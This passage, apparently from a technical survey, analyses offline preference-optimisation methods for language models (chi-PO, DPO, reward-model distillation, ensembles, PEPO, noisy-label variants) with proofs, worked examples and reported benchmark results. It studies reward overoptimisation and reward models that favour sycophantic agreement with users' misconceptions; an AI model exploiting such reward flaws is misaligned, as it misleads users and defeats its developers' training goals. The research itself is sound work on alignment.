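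### What the theorem promises

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues rests on these assumptions:

- Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- The reference model wrote both responses in every pair.
- The set of policies Π that the model can represent includes the best policy under the true reward and the combined penalty.
- For every policy in Π, the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

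Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, chi-PO's output π̂ satisfies the following for every comparison policy π\* at once, up to a constant factor:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\, C^{\pi^*} \;+\; \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\, n}$$

With the best beta for a particular π\*, the sum is of the same order as its first term, which is the form of a single-policy guarantee.

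The last assumption caps every ratio in Π at roughly V/β, which guarantees some coverage of every policy and so may seem to assume the result. Huang and colleagues reply that the cap is not a real restriction under their penalty, because chi-PO's target policy already satisfies it and one could discard every policy that doesn't. The same argument fails for DPO, because its target policy may need ratios as large as exp(R/β), and a set that excluded such policies could exclude the target. Huang and colleagues also show that substituting the cap into an all-policy guarantee would give a looser bound than theirs.

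Still, V isn't necessarily small for a real language model. The assumption covers all possible responses, including those that appear in no training pair, but the clip in the loss acts only on training pairs. Discarding the policies that violate the assumption would require checking every pair of responses under every policy.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage version that avoids V. It fits an explicit reward model with a bounded range, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning with a slightly smoothed chi-squared penalty. In its bound, the number of labelled pairs needs to grow only with the complexity of the reward model, while the number of unlabelled prompts, which are cheap to collect, grows with the complexity of the policy. However, this version again requires sampling from the policy during training.

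### How the proof splits the error

The proof treats the trained policy π̂ as if it were derived from a reward model, r̂ = βφ(π̂/π_ref), although chi-PO never trains one. Minimising the chi-PO loss is the same as fitting r̂ to the labels by maximum likelihood, so r̂ is accurate on the reference model's responses. Its root-mean-square error in reward differences on those responses, ε, shrinks like 1/√n.

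A second fact links this reward to the policy. The trained policy is exactly the one that maximises its own implicit reward r̂ minus the combined penalty. This holds however badly training went, because r̂ is defined so as to make it true. It follows that π\* can't score higher than π̂ on that penalised objective, and the shortfall in true quality is at most the sum of two errors:

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \beta\, C^{\pi^*}}_{\text{undervaluing } \pi^*} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\hat{\pi}}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\, C^{\hat{\pi}}}_{\text{overvaluing } \hat{\pi}}$$

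(Constants are left out.) The first error is bias. The penalised objective may score a good policy too low because r̂ is imperfect and because the penalty lowers the score of any policy that differs from the reference model. A larger beta increases this bias.

The second error is overoptimisation. Training may have found a policy whose reward r̂ overestimates, and C^π̂ could be very large. But the penalty grows in proportion to C^π̂, while the possible error grows only with its square root, so the possible error minus the penalty is at most ε²/(2β) for any policy. A smaller β raises this limit, and setting β near ε/√C^{π\*} balances the two errors.

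Every step of this argument except the last also holds for DPO, whose trained policy maximises its implicit reward minus a KL penalty. Suppose ε is 0.01, beta is 0.1, and the policy always gives one response with a reference probability of one in a million. The error could then be as large as 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, but the KL penalty would offset only 1.4 of it. The chi-squared penalty on the same policy would be about 50,000.

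### The four-response example with the new penalty

In the four-response example, the learned reward swaps the scores of the rare good response and the rare bad one. Chi-PO fits the same wrong reward as DPO because the pairs contain nothing to correct it, but it derives a different policy from that reward. With β = 0.1, solving z + log z = (r − Z)/β for each response gives ratios of 1.45 for the decent response, 5.2 for the bad one and 0.04 for the other two.

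| Beta | DPO: decent | DPO: bad | DPO: true reward | Chi-PO: decent | Chi-PO: bad | Chi-PO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.096 | 0.328 | 0.548 | 0.069 | 0.317 |
| 0.56 | 0.620 | 0.151 | 0.335 | 0.584 | 0.085 | 0.329 |
| 0.3 | 0.588 | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.646 | 0.118 | 0.349 |
| 0.14 | 0.218 | 0.776 | 0.110 | 0.731 | 0.201 | 0.373 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.937 | 0.032 | 0.723 | 0.259 | 0.364 |
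| 0.05 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.275 |

Chi-PO's best true reward is 0.373, a modest gain on DPO's 0.335. The methods differ more in how much a poor choice of beta lowers the reward. Chi-PO outperforms the reference model until beta falls to about 0.057, while DPO does so only down to about 0.29. Chi-PO also keeps the decent response above its reference probability of 0.50 until beta falls to about 0.044, so it avoids displacement over most of the range where displacement occurs with DPO.

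If the tie between the two reward functions had been broken in favour of the right one, chi-PO would have done worse than DPO, scoring 0.62 against 0.97 with a beta of 0.1. If a fair coin broke the tie, the averages would be 0.49 for chi-PO and 0.50 for DPO. Chi-PO narrows the range of outcomes without raising the average, and a penalty can do no more than that when the data don't distinguish between the reward functions.

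Huang and colleagues show on the two-prompt version that the advantage grows with more data. The table gives each method's shortfall against always choosing the well-covered response on both prompts. These results are for the best beta for each method, with the tie still broken the wrong way.

| Preference pairs | DPO | Chi-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00003 |

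DPO needs a large enough β to avoid the bad response, and the required value shrinks only as 1/log n. Chi-PO can lower β much faster because the ratio of the bad response's policy probability to its reference probability grows in proportion to 1/β, and the reference probability falls in proportion to 1/n.

### Summaries from a small model

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation data, in what they call preliminary evaluations. The reference model was a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the data set, in random order. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size. The table gives the win rate of the final checkpoint, averaged over three random seeds, with its standard error.

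| Beta | Epochs | Chi-PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

Chi-PO's best score is 0.7 points higher than DPO's, which is well within the noise, so someone who had already found a good beta and stopping point for DPO would have gained nothing measurable by switching. But chi-PO was less sensitive to a small beta and to longer training. At a beta of 0.005, DPO's summaries lost almost every comparison, while chi-PO's win rate stayed near 50%. At a beta of 0.05, a second epoch lowered DPO's score by five points and chi-PO's by almost nothing.

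Chi-PO still got worse with enough training. At a beta of 0.05, it lost about eight points between the second and fourth epochs and ended below 50%. The theorem covers only the policy that minimises the loss under its assumptions, not the path gradient descent takes.

Three features of the comparison favour chi-PO. The table reports only final checkpoints, but DPO's win rate, measured every 250 steps, peaked at around half an epoch, so a developer who compared checkpoints would have kept that one. The same beta also regularises chi-PO more strongly than DPO, because chi-PO's standard penalty is DPO's penalty plus an added term. The DPO runs at a beta of 0.005 show that this value is far too small for DPO, so they are not evidence that DPO fails when properly tuned.

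The third is the amount of tuning. Huang and colleagues ran a grid search over four combinations of two extra settings for chi-PO, and ran no equivalent search for DPO. If they chose the best combination using the same win rates they reported, that alone could account for about a point of chi-PO's advantage over DPO.

### Long responses and the version that was trained

The loss in those experiments was not quite the one in the theorem. Huang and colleagues found that the ratios could make training unstable, and used

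$$\tilde{\phi}(z) = \exp\big(\mathrm{clip}_{[-88,\,20]}(\alpha \log z)\big) + \gamma \log z$$

with α set to ¼ or 1 and γ to 0.1 or 1. Ignoring the clip, this is z^α + γ log z. Setting both to 1 gives chi-PO's original function. Their list of settings indicates that only the two-epoch runs at a beta of 0.05 used the full chi-squared term, and that all the others used z^¼.

The reason is that responses are long, and the ratio z is a product over tokens, so small per-token changes compound. If a policy raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.1, log z is 20 and z is about 490 million. If that response is the chosen one, the pair's loss vanishes and the pair stops affecting training. If it is the rejected one, an unclipped loss is in the tens of millions, and a single step could ruin the model. With α at ¼, the same response contributes e^5, or about 148, which an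 optimiser can handle.

The gentler exponent removes much of the protection. When R is 1 and beta is 0.05, the full penalty lets no response become more than 21 times as likely as under the reference model. With α at ¼ and γ at 1, the limit is about 16,000 times. In the runs with beta at 0.005 and γ at 0.1, it was about 1.6 billion. Huang and colleagues state that these weaker penalties, which are between KL and chi-squared in strength, also have single-policy guarantees with a slower rate in n, but they don't write out the proof. The experiments therefore support the general idea of a penalty stronger than KL more than they support chi-squared in particular.

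Another difficulty is that z is a ratio for the whole response. If z can't exceed 21, log z can't exceed about 3, which is an average of 0.015 per token over 200 tokens. That is a very small change for a response that annotators clearly preferred. The penalty also treats every rare wording as poorly covered by the data, even if it paraphrases a common response that annotators saw many times. The coverage coefficient in Liu and colleagues' theorem for the SFT term can stay small in such a case, but Huang and colleagues concede that their technique doesn't seem able to obtain coefficients of this kind.

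### Beta and the range of rewards

The best beta in the theorem depends on C^{π\*}, and therefore on the policy the developer hopes to match. When C^{π\*} is unknown, Huang and colleagues suggest a beta proportional to 1/√n, which gives a guarantee for all comparison policies but makes the bound grow with C instead of √C. They also prove that when the policies come from a class of bounded reward functions, a single value of beta achieves the better rate for every comparison policy. That value depends on the true quality of policies, which the developer doesn't know, and they write that it is unclear how to choose it from data. In practice, the developer has to search for beta using a trusted judge, as in DPO, although the summarisation results suggest that the search can be coarser.

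The bound is also far too loose for estimating how many pairs a project needs. If R = 1, V = 2, the coverage coefficient is 1 and log(|Π|/δ) = 100, the constants in the detailed version of the theorem imply that about ten billion pairs are needed to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1. The number grows with e^{4R}, so raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies it by about 3,000, before counting any increase in V.

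Huang and colleagues attribute the exponential to the Bradley-Terry model and note that it appears in all earlier analyses. Under this model, annotators agree 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, so telling the two gaps apart takes many labels.

More informative labels could help. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* combines the reward implied by comparisons with an estimate from ratings, weighting each according to its error. With a mixed chi-squared and KL penalty, it obtains a single-policy guarantee, and the error in its bound is at most twice that of the better source. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends chi-PO to less informative labels, namely preferences that have been corrupted, or randomised to protect annotators' privacy.

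### When other models wrote the responses

Chi-PO uses the reference model's probabilities as a measure of how much annotators have seen. That works only if the reference model generated the responses in the training data. Barla and colleagues tested this on a small problem with three possible responses. When the data came from the reference model, chi-PO beat DPO, as the theory predicts. When the data came from a different distribution, both methods failed.

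DPO failed because the data still covered some policies poorly. Chi-PO failed because it treated its reward estimate for a poor response as reliable when the reference model gave that response often, and its high estimate for the best response as unreliable when the reference model gave it rarely. Barla and colleagues' own method, which uses an ensemble instead of the reference probabilities, still worked.

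A case with two possible responses shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent response 1% of the time and a worthless one the other 99%, with rewards of 1 and 0. Other models wrote the training pairs, and thousands of comparisons have determined both rewards exactly. With beta set to 0.1, DPO gives the excellent response 99.6% of the time, while Chi-PO gives it 8.7% of the time. More labels wouldn't change either figure, because the rewards are already known.

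This mismatch is common. UltraFeedback and the TL;DR comparisons both have it, and the latter date from 2020, before Pythia existed. A developer can measure the mismatch before training by comparing the reference model's log-probabilities for responses in the data with those for its own samples. If the responses in the data are far less likely than the samples, chi-PO's penalty will hold the policy back from those responses even though annotators have judged them.

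### Is KL enough with explicit pessimism?

Huang and colleagues blame overoptimisation on the weakness of the KL penalty. Later theory suggests that KL fails only when nothing else supplies pessimism. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the KL penalty but subtract a bonus from the learned reward before optimising it. The bonus is large wherever reward functions that match on the data could still differ.

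In the four-response example, the two candidate reward functions agree on the common responses and disagree on the rare ones, so the bonus lowers the learned reward of only the rare ones. Suppose it lowers the bad response's learned reward from 1 to 0. The KL-penalised policy at a beta of 0.1 then gives the decent response 99.4% of the time and has a true quality of 0.497. This is higher than chi-PO achieves at any beta, because the bonus penalises uncertain responses, while the chi-squared penalty restrains every large move away from the reference policy.

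Zhao and colleagues prove that this algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε to get within ε of the best policy, where earlier results with single-policy coverage needed 1/ε². They also prove that some dependence on single-policy coverage is unavoidable with KL. For penalties whose f is strongly convex, which include chi-squared but not KL, they reach the 1/ε rate without a bonus or any coverage condition.

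That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Zhao and colleagues measure success by reward minus the penalty. A policy with almost the best penalised score may still fall short of π\* in raw reward by β times the divergence of π\* from the reference model. For chi-squared, keeping that shortfall below ε requires a β of about 2ε/C^{π\*}. Their sample size is proportional to 1/(βε), so it becomes proportional to C^{π\*}/ε². It therefore depends on coverage again and grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' theorem.

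*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves the 1/ε rate for forward KL, again with explicit pessimism and single-policy coverage. An SFT term on the reference model's samples amounts to a forward-KL penalty. All three divergences can therefore support a good guarantee, but they differ in how much they require beyond the penalty itself, such as explicit pessimism.

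The bonus is hard to compute for a language model. When there are only a few possible responses, it depends on how often each one appears in the data. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues point to heuristic approximations, while Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can compute such a bonus faithfully at this scale. Chi-PO is more practical because its pessimism comes from two log-probabilities already available in the training code.

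### Preferences that no reward can describe

All these guarantees assume that a reward function explains people's choices, which rules out cycles in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Without that assumption there may be no best response, so Huang and colleagues aim for a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats on average. Their Theorem 7.1 shows that good coverage of the winner is no longer enough. The reference model covers a winner well in both of the problems they construct, with ratios of at most 2, but every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however many pairs it has.

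An example with three responses, A, B and C, shows why. Annotators are evenly split between A and B, and the data contain no comparisons with C. C might tie with A and always beat B, which would make A a safe choice and B a losing one, or it might tie with B and always beat A. The data are the same in both cases, and a policy that chooses A and B equally often loses to C in both. This can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because a tie between A and B means that they have equal rewards and must do equally well against C.

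Huang and colleagues offer an iterative version of chi-PO for this setting. It fits a preference model to the pairs, then repeatedly updates the policy to do well against its previous version under a chi-squared penalty. Its guarantee requires the data to cover, for any policy, some response strategy that does nearly as well against that policy as the best strategy does. This condition is stronger than covering only the winner but weaker than covering every policy.

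## Labelling the pairs with several reward models

In chi-PO, as in DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model. Fisch and colleagues instead train a separate reward model on the preference pairs, without returning to reinforcement learning. They score both responses in every pair with this model, then train the policy to reproduce the difference between the two scores. The method is called reward model distillation, after the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

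### From labels to scores

The reward model r comes from the same maximum-likelihood fit as in the first stage of RLHF. The developer runs it over the data set once and stores the scores. Policy training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \Delta_\theta\big)^2\Big]$$

where Δ_θ is the policy's implicit reward gap between the two responses, exactly as in DPO. Only the loss function and the data format change. Scoring is cheap because the reward model reads finished responses and doesn't generate text, and the work can run in parallel. The reward model can also be larger or smaller than the policy.

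The loss uses no labels, so the developer can add pairs that no annotator has judged. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible combination of responses, a policy that minimises the loss also maximises the RLHF objective for that reward model. Real data sets never come close to that coverage, and adding unjudged pairs to fill the gaps has its own risk, as the four-response example will show.

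### A finite target for each pair

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen summary from the worked DPO example 1.0 higher than the rejected one.

| Implicit reward gap | DPO loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 4.00 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas the distillation loss reaches zero at a gap of 1 and rises beyond it, so its gradient reduces the gap of an overconfident policy. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 1 means the policy has shifted the log-odds between the two summaries by 10. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the best probability for the rejected response is above zero whatever probability the chosen one has.

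Distillation constrains the gap between the two responses but not the probability of either one. The policy that lowered the chosen summary to −47 and the rejected one to −55 also has a gap of 1, so its distillation loss is zero. Until the gap reaches its target, a gradient step on one pair has the same direction as in DPO, so the chosen response can still lose probability.

IPO also has a finite target, but it is 1 for every pair. Distillation can give a near-tie a target of 0.1 and a clear win a target of 3, and the target can be negative if the annotator's label looks like a mistake. Using the same target for every pair can also make the targets conflict. If C beat B and B beat A, IPO puts C two units above A. Adding a comparison in which C beat A should strengthen that conclusion, but Fisch and colleagues show that it shrinks the distance to 4/3, because the target for that pair is also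 1. Distillation can fit all three pairs at once because its targets are differences between scores, so the target for C over A equals the sum of the other two.

With one label per pair, the Bradley-Terry loss favours infinite score differences. Distillation removes this problem from the policy's training but not from the reward model's. Fisch and colleagues argue that an explicit reward model is easier to regularise. It is also easier to check, because a rising loss on held-out pairs reveals inflated score differences before policy training begins.

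### Why scores from the same pairs can help

A reward model trained on the preference pairs contains no information beyond what is in the pairs, so it isn't obvious how the policy could learn more from the model's scores than from the original labels.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) raise this objection and answer it with a controlled experiment. They relabelled Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with an oracle reward model. They then trained a DPO policy and an explicit preference model from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoints (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters), using the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The explicit model's probabilities on held-out pairs were closer to the oracle's, and it ranked newly generated responses more accurately. They argue that a good solution is easier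 to find when the model only has to map its internal representation of a response to a score, whereas DPO has to express the same preference through the likelihood of the entire text.

Zhang and colleagues distil probabilities instead of scores. Their target for each pair mixes the annotator's label with the explicit model's probability, which limits the damage if that model is poor. If the model gives the chosen response a 73% chance of being preferred and the two are weighted equally, the target is 86.5% and the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.9. They report quality comparable to iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates and labels new responses, in about 42% less training time. Their theory predicts an advantage over DPO only when the explicit model is accurate enough.

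### Adding more reward models

One reward model can be wrong in ways that fit the data perfectly, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a set of them, 𝓢. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{r_i \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i, \pi_\theta) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

Each mini-batch uses only the reward model whose score differences the policy already matches best. The second term, weighted by γ, is the forward-KL penalty given by an SFT term on samples from the reference model.

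Taking the *best* match looks like the opposite of worst-case reasoning, and it takes a theorem to connect the two. The pessimistic aim is to find the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r_i \in \mathcal{S}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r_i] \Big\} - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each reward model induces one policy, the reference model reweighted by exp(r_i/β). According to Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues, the induced policy with the lowest forward KL from the reference model solves the pessimistic problem. This would justify the loss, because its first term moves the policy towards one of the induced policies and its second term favours the one that differs least from the reference model.

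When the reward models agree about which response is better, this works as intended. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, and two reward models score the first higher by 2.0 and 0.5. An untrained policy has a gap of zero, so the reward model with the smaller gap fits it better, and training settles near 0.5, which is also the worst-case answer.

### Two opposed reward models

Now suppose the reward models disagree completely, with one giving the two responses rewards of (1, 0) and the other giving them (0, 1). The reference model still chooses each response half the time. Any shift towards one response loses reward under one of the models, so the worst-case optimum is to stay at the reference model, with a guaranteed improvement of 0.

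Neither reward model induces that policy. With beta at 0.1, each reward model induces a policy that gives the response that model scores highest 99.995% of the time and scores −0.57 on the pessimistic objective. Under the theorem, one of these two policies would be the optimum, so the theorem is false as stated.

The error is in the appendix. The proof exchanges the maximum over policies and the minimum over reward models on the grounds that the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the policy. The exchange also requires the set of reward models to be convex, a condition Liu and colleagues state in their derivation of the SFT term. The condition is missing from this proof, and the theorem defines the set as a finite list. Adding every weighted average of the two opposed models to the set would repair the example, because their equal mixture rates both responses 0.5 and induces the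 reference model.

The practical loss has the same weakness. If every pair compares these two responses, the optimal policy gives one of them more than 99.99% of the time at γ = 0.01, the highest value Fisch and colleagues used. At γ = 1 the figure falls to 68%, but no finite γ makes the reference model optimal.

The failure can also happen without a tie. Suppose three reward models score the first response above the second by 2.0, 0.5 and −0.4. The last gap is closest to the untrained policy's gap of zero, so training on this pair alone moves the policy towards it and ends with the first response at about 2%, even though two of the three models score that response higher. The worst-case optimum is again the reference model. Training on a batch of many pairs reduces the problem, because the policy then moves towards the reward model that is closest on average over the batch.

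The objection does not apply to the version with one reward model and a forward-KL penalty. Fisch and colleagues show that this version is robust to every reward function within a certain squared distance of the trained one, and those functions form a convex set.

### The four-response example again

In the four-response example, two reward functions fit the data equally well but swap the scores of the rare good response and the rare bad one. The result of distilling from them depends on which pairs the developer scores. The table is for a policy that can set each response's probability separately, with a beta of 0.1 and, where the loss includes a forward-KL penalty, a very small γ.

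| Training | Decent | Good | Bad | Worthless | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward function, all possible pairs scored | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.000 | 0.03 |
| Either function, only the annotated pairs scored, with forward KL | 0.895 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Exact worst case over both functions | 0.830 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.50 |

Scoring all pairs with the wrong reward function gives finite but wrong targets and reproduces DPO's failure exactly. Using both functions in the ensemble loss doesn't reliably help, because the two induced policies have the same forward KL and training can end at either one, with a true quality of 0.03 or 0.97.

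The annotated pairs contain only common responses, on which the two functions agree. If the developer scores only those pairs, the forward-KL penalty keeps the rare responses at their reference probabilities, and the result is as good as the exact worst case. A neural network shares parameters between responses, so in practice the probabilities of the rare ones will move more than in this calculation. Adding unjudged pairs brings the training set closer to the coverage that the equivalence with RLHF requires, but their labels are reward-model predictions that may be wrong. The developer should check the scores against a judge before adding these pairs.

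### Summaries with a misleading length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested the methods on training data with a misleading length bias, which they introduced by selecting pairs. They first trained an oracle reward model on the TL;DR comparisons and relabelled every pair with it. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, counting a summary as longer if it had at least 10% more tokens. Keeping the oracle's labels, they then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the preferred summary was the longer one in 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of pairs.

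For the ensemble, they drew five subsets from each training set, with the longer summary preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of pairs, and trained one reward model on each. The reward models and policies all started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. They scored each policy by the oracle's average reward for its summaries of held-out posts.

| Method | What the policy fits | Forward-KL penalty | Result |
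|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | Labels | No | Baselines |
| Pessimistic DPO | Labels | Yes | No benefit relative to the distillation methods |
| Distilled DPO | One reward model | No | Best when bias is above 0.6 |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO | One reward model | Yes | Beats DPO and IPO at a bias of 0.5 or below |
| Ensemble DPO | Five reward models | Yes | Generally best at a bias of 0.5 or below |

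Distilled DPO and ensemble DPO also beat DPO and IPO by statistically significant margins at a bias of 0.5 or below. Distilled DPO's lead over both baselines was also significant above 0.6. The comparison was fair to the baselines because DPO got the same search over seven values of beta as the other DPO variants, and every method used a validation set to choose its settings and select the model. The error bars reflect the sampling of test examples but not variation between training runs, which pilot studies suggested was small.

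The penalty in pessimistic DPO worked as intended, slowing both the fall in the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses and the rise in KL divergence. Pessimistic DPO still didn't match distillation, which suggests that the softer targets mattered more than the penalty.

Fisch and colleagues checked which reward model the policy matched best on each training example, and it was often one trained to favour the opposite length from the data. They credit the ensemble's gain to this ability to learn from reward models that don't share the data's bias. But the oracle favours longer summaries, so moving against the data was right for the short-biased sets and wrong for the long-biased ones. This fits the finding that a single reward model did best above 0.6.

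The loss itself probably produces this pattern. In data that favour short summaries, a reward model that scores brevity highly usually favours the chosen response for both its content and its length, so its score differences are large. In a reward model that scores length highly, the two effects partly cancel, so the differences are small. If content contributes 1.0 and length 0.8, the differences are 1.8 and 0.2, and a policy that starts from a gap of zero is much closer to the second. If this explanation is right, the ensemble tends to counteract whichever correlation dominates the data, whether or not that correlation is spurious.

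### Data without a planted bias

On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, where Fisch and colleagues introduced no bias, the gains were small. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble DPO against SFT model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Distilled DPO against SFT model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against SFT model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
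| Distilled DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Distillation from one reward model tied with DPO when the judge compared them directly, and adding four more reward models gave it a lead of less than three points.

An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run gave no gain. This ensemble takes the least compute to build, but its members learned from the same pairs in the same order, so their scores differ little.

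### Errors that every member shares

The idea of an ensemble came from online training. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) optimised policies against cautious combinations of several reward models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one such combination, which subtracts the variance across five independently trained models from the reward. It reports that this greatly reduced overoptimisation, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of several samples.

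Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models did better than single models, and that they generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seed. But even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some exploits, because all the members made similar errors.

An ensemble can detect errors only when its members disagree. Suppose five reward models overrate 300-word summaries by 2.0 on average, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the five scores is then typically about 0.35 below the mean, so even that score is about 1.65 too high. Adding more models barely helps, and their close agreement makes the inflated scores look reliable.

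Recent measurements show that reward models share errors of this kind. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took a set of prompts containing a misconception and scored 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each. The agreeing responses had a higher average reward on a significant share of prompts, and this share was similar across public reward models with different architectures. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When a model had ranked the right answer first, a user's wrong suggestion reversed the ranking 22% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. An ensemble can make some use of these differences in the strength of the bias, but all five models had it.

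### Ensembles of policies

Barla and colleagues build the ensemble from policies instead of reward models. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), splits the pairs into disjoint subsets and trains a low-rank adapter on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. To generate text, it scores each response by the lowest probability any member gives it, then rescales the scores. If we ignore a correction factor for each member, a response with probabilities of 8%, 6% and 0.5% scores 0.5%, while one with 5%, 4% and 6% scores 4%. PEPO is therefore more likely to generate the second response, even though the first has the highest probability from a single member.

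This gives PEPO a single-policy guarantee that, unlike chi-PO's, doesn't depend on knowing which model wrote the responses. The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and the bound grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses, so it is nearly uninformative for language. The guarantee also requires many ensemble members. A problem with one prompt and three responses needs 16 members for 90% confidence, whereas the experiments mostly worked best with two or three. For two of the models, adding more members made results worse because each member had less data.

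On UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B trained with PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model, against 70.7% with chi-PO and 69.7% with DPO plus an SFT term. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. All figures are for each method's best epoch. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and PEPO, unlike chi-PO, was designed for that situation.

Exact sampling from PEPO's ensemble draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it slows down on prompts where the members disagree. Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation that combines the members token by token, but it still generates more slowly than DPO's single model. PEPO also doesn't produce a single checkpoint, so it can't easily serve as an intermediate stage before further training.

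### Softer labels without extra reward models

Several methods adjust for doubtful labels inside the DPO loss. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) subtracts the standard deviation u of each response's reward from that reward, so the loss for a pair becomes −log σ(Δ + u_w − u_l). If the chosen response is the more uncertain one, the policy needs a smaller gap to reach the same loss. The optimum is still at an infinite gap, because adding a constant to Δ changes only how fast the pair's weight fades. The method also needs an estimate of u, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, which derives a loss of the same form, calls uncertainty estimation for neural networks an open problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) learns a noise scale for each prompt and combines it with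 margins based on how strong the preference was.

The simplest option is cDPO. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) summarises it as replacing every hard label with a soft one based on an assumed noise rate. At a noise rate of 10%, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 for every pair. cDPO therefore gives a finite target without a reward model, so a developer considering distillation should compare distillation with both cDPO and DPO.

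Two newer methods try to find the wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the policy's reward gap to estimate whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also weights pairs by the policy's reward gaps, and tests both methods on UltraFeedback with deliberately flipped labels. Its policy trained with 10% of labels flipped won 53.4% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, and its policy trained with 30% flipped won 55.1%.

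It is surprising that a policy trained on worse labels won, and more surprising that *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* only matched PLC-DPO, because its corrections fell on flipped pairs about twice as often as chance would predict, while PLC-DPO's did so no more often than chance. Most of the improvement probably came from softening the labels, and little from finding the bad ones. This agrees with the summarisation results, where replacing hard labels with finite targets helped more than a penalty did. The judge in these tests was a single reward model, so it may share the errors discussed above.

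### What an ensemble costs

Fisch and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 steps on 32 TPU chips and each reward model for 3,000 steps on 16, both at about 0.1 steps per second. That is roughly 890 chip-hours for a policy and 130 for a reward model, so five reward models add about 75% to the compute for one policy run. They add only about 11% to a search over seven values of β, because every run can reuse the stored scores. The forward-KL penalty also requires samples from the reference model and adds another setting, γ, although in later experiments a constant γ worked as well as a gradually rising one.

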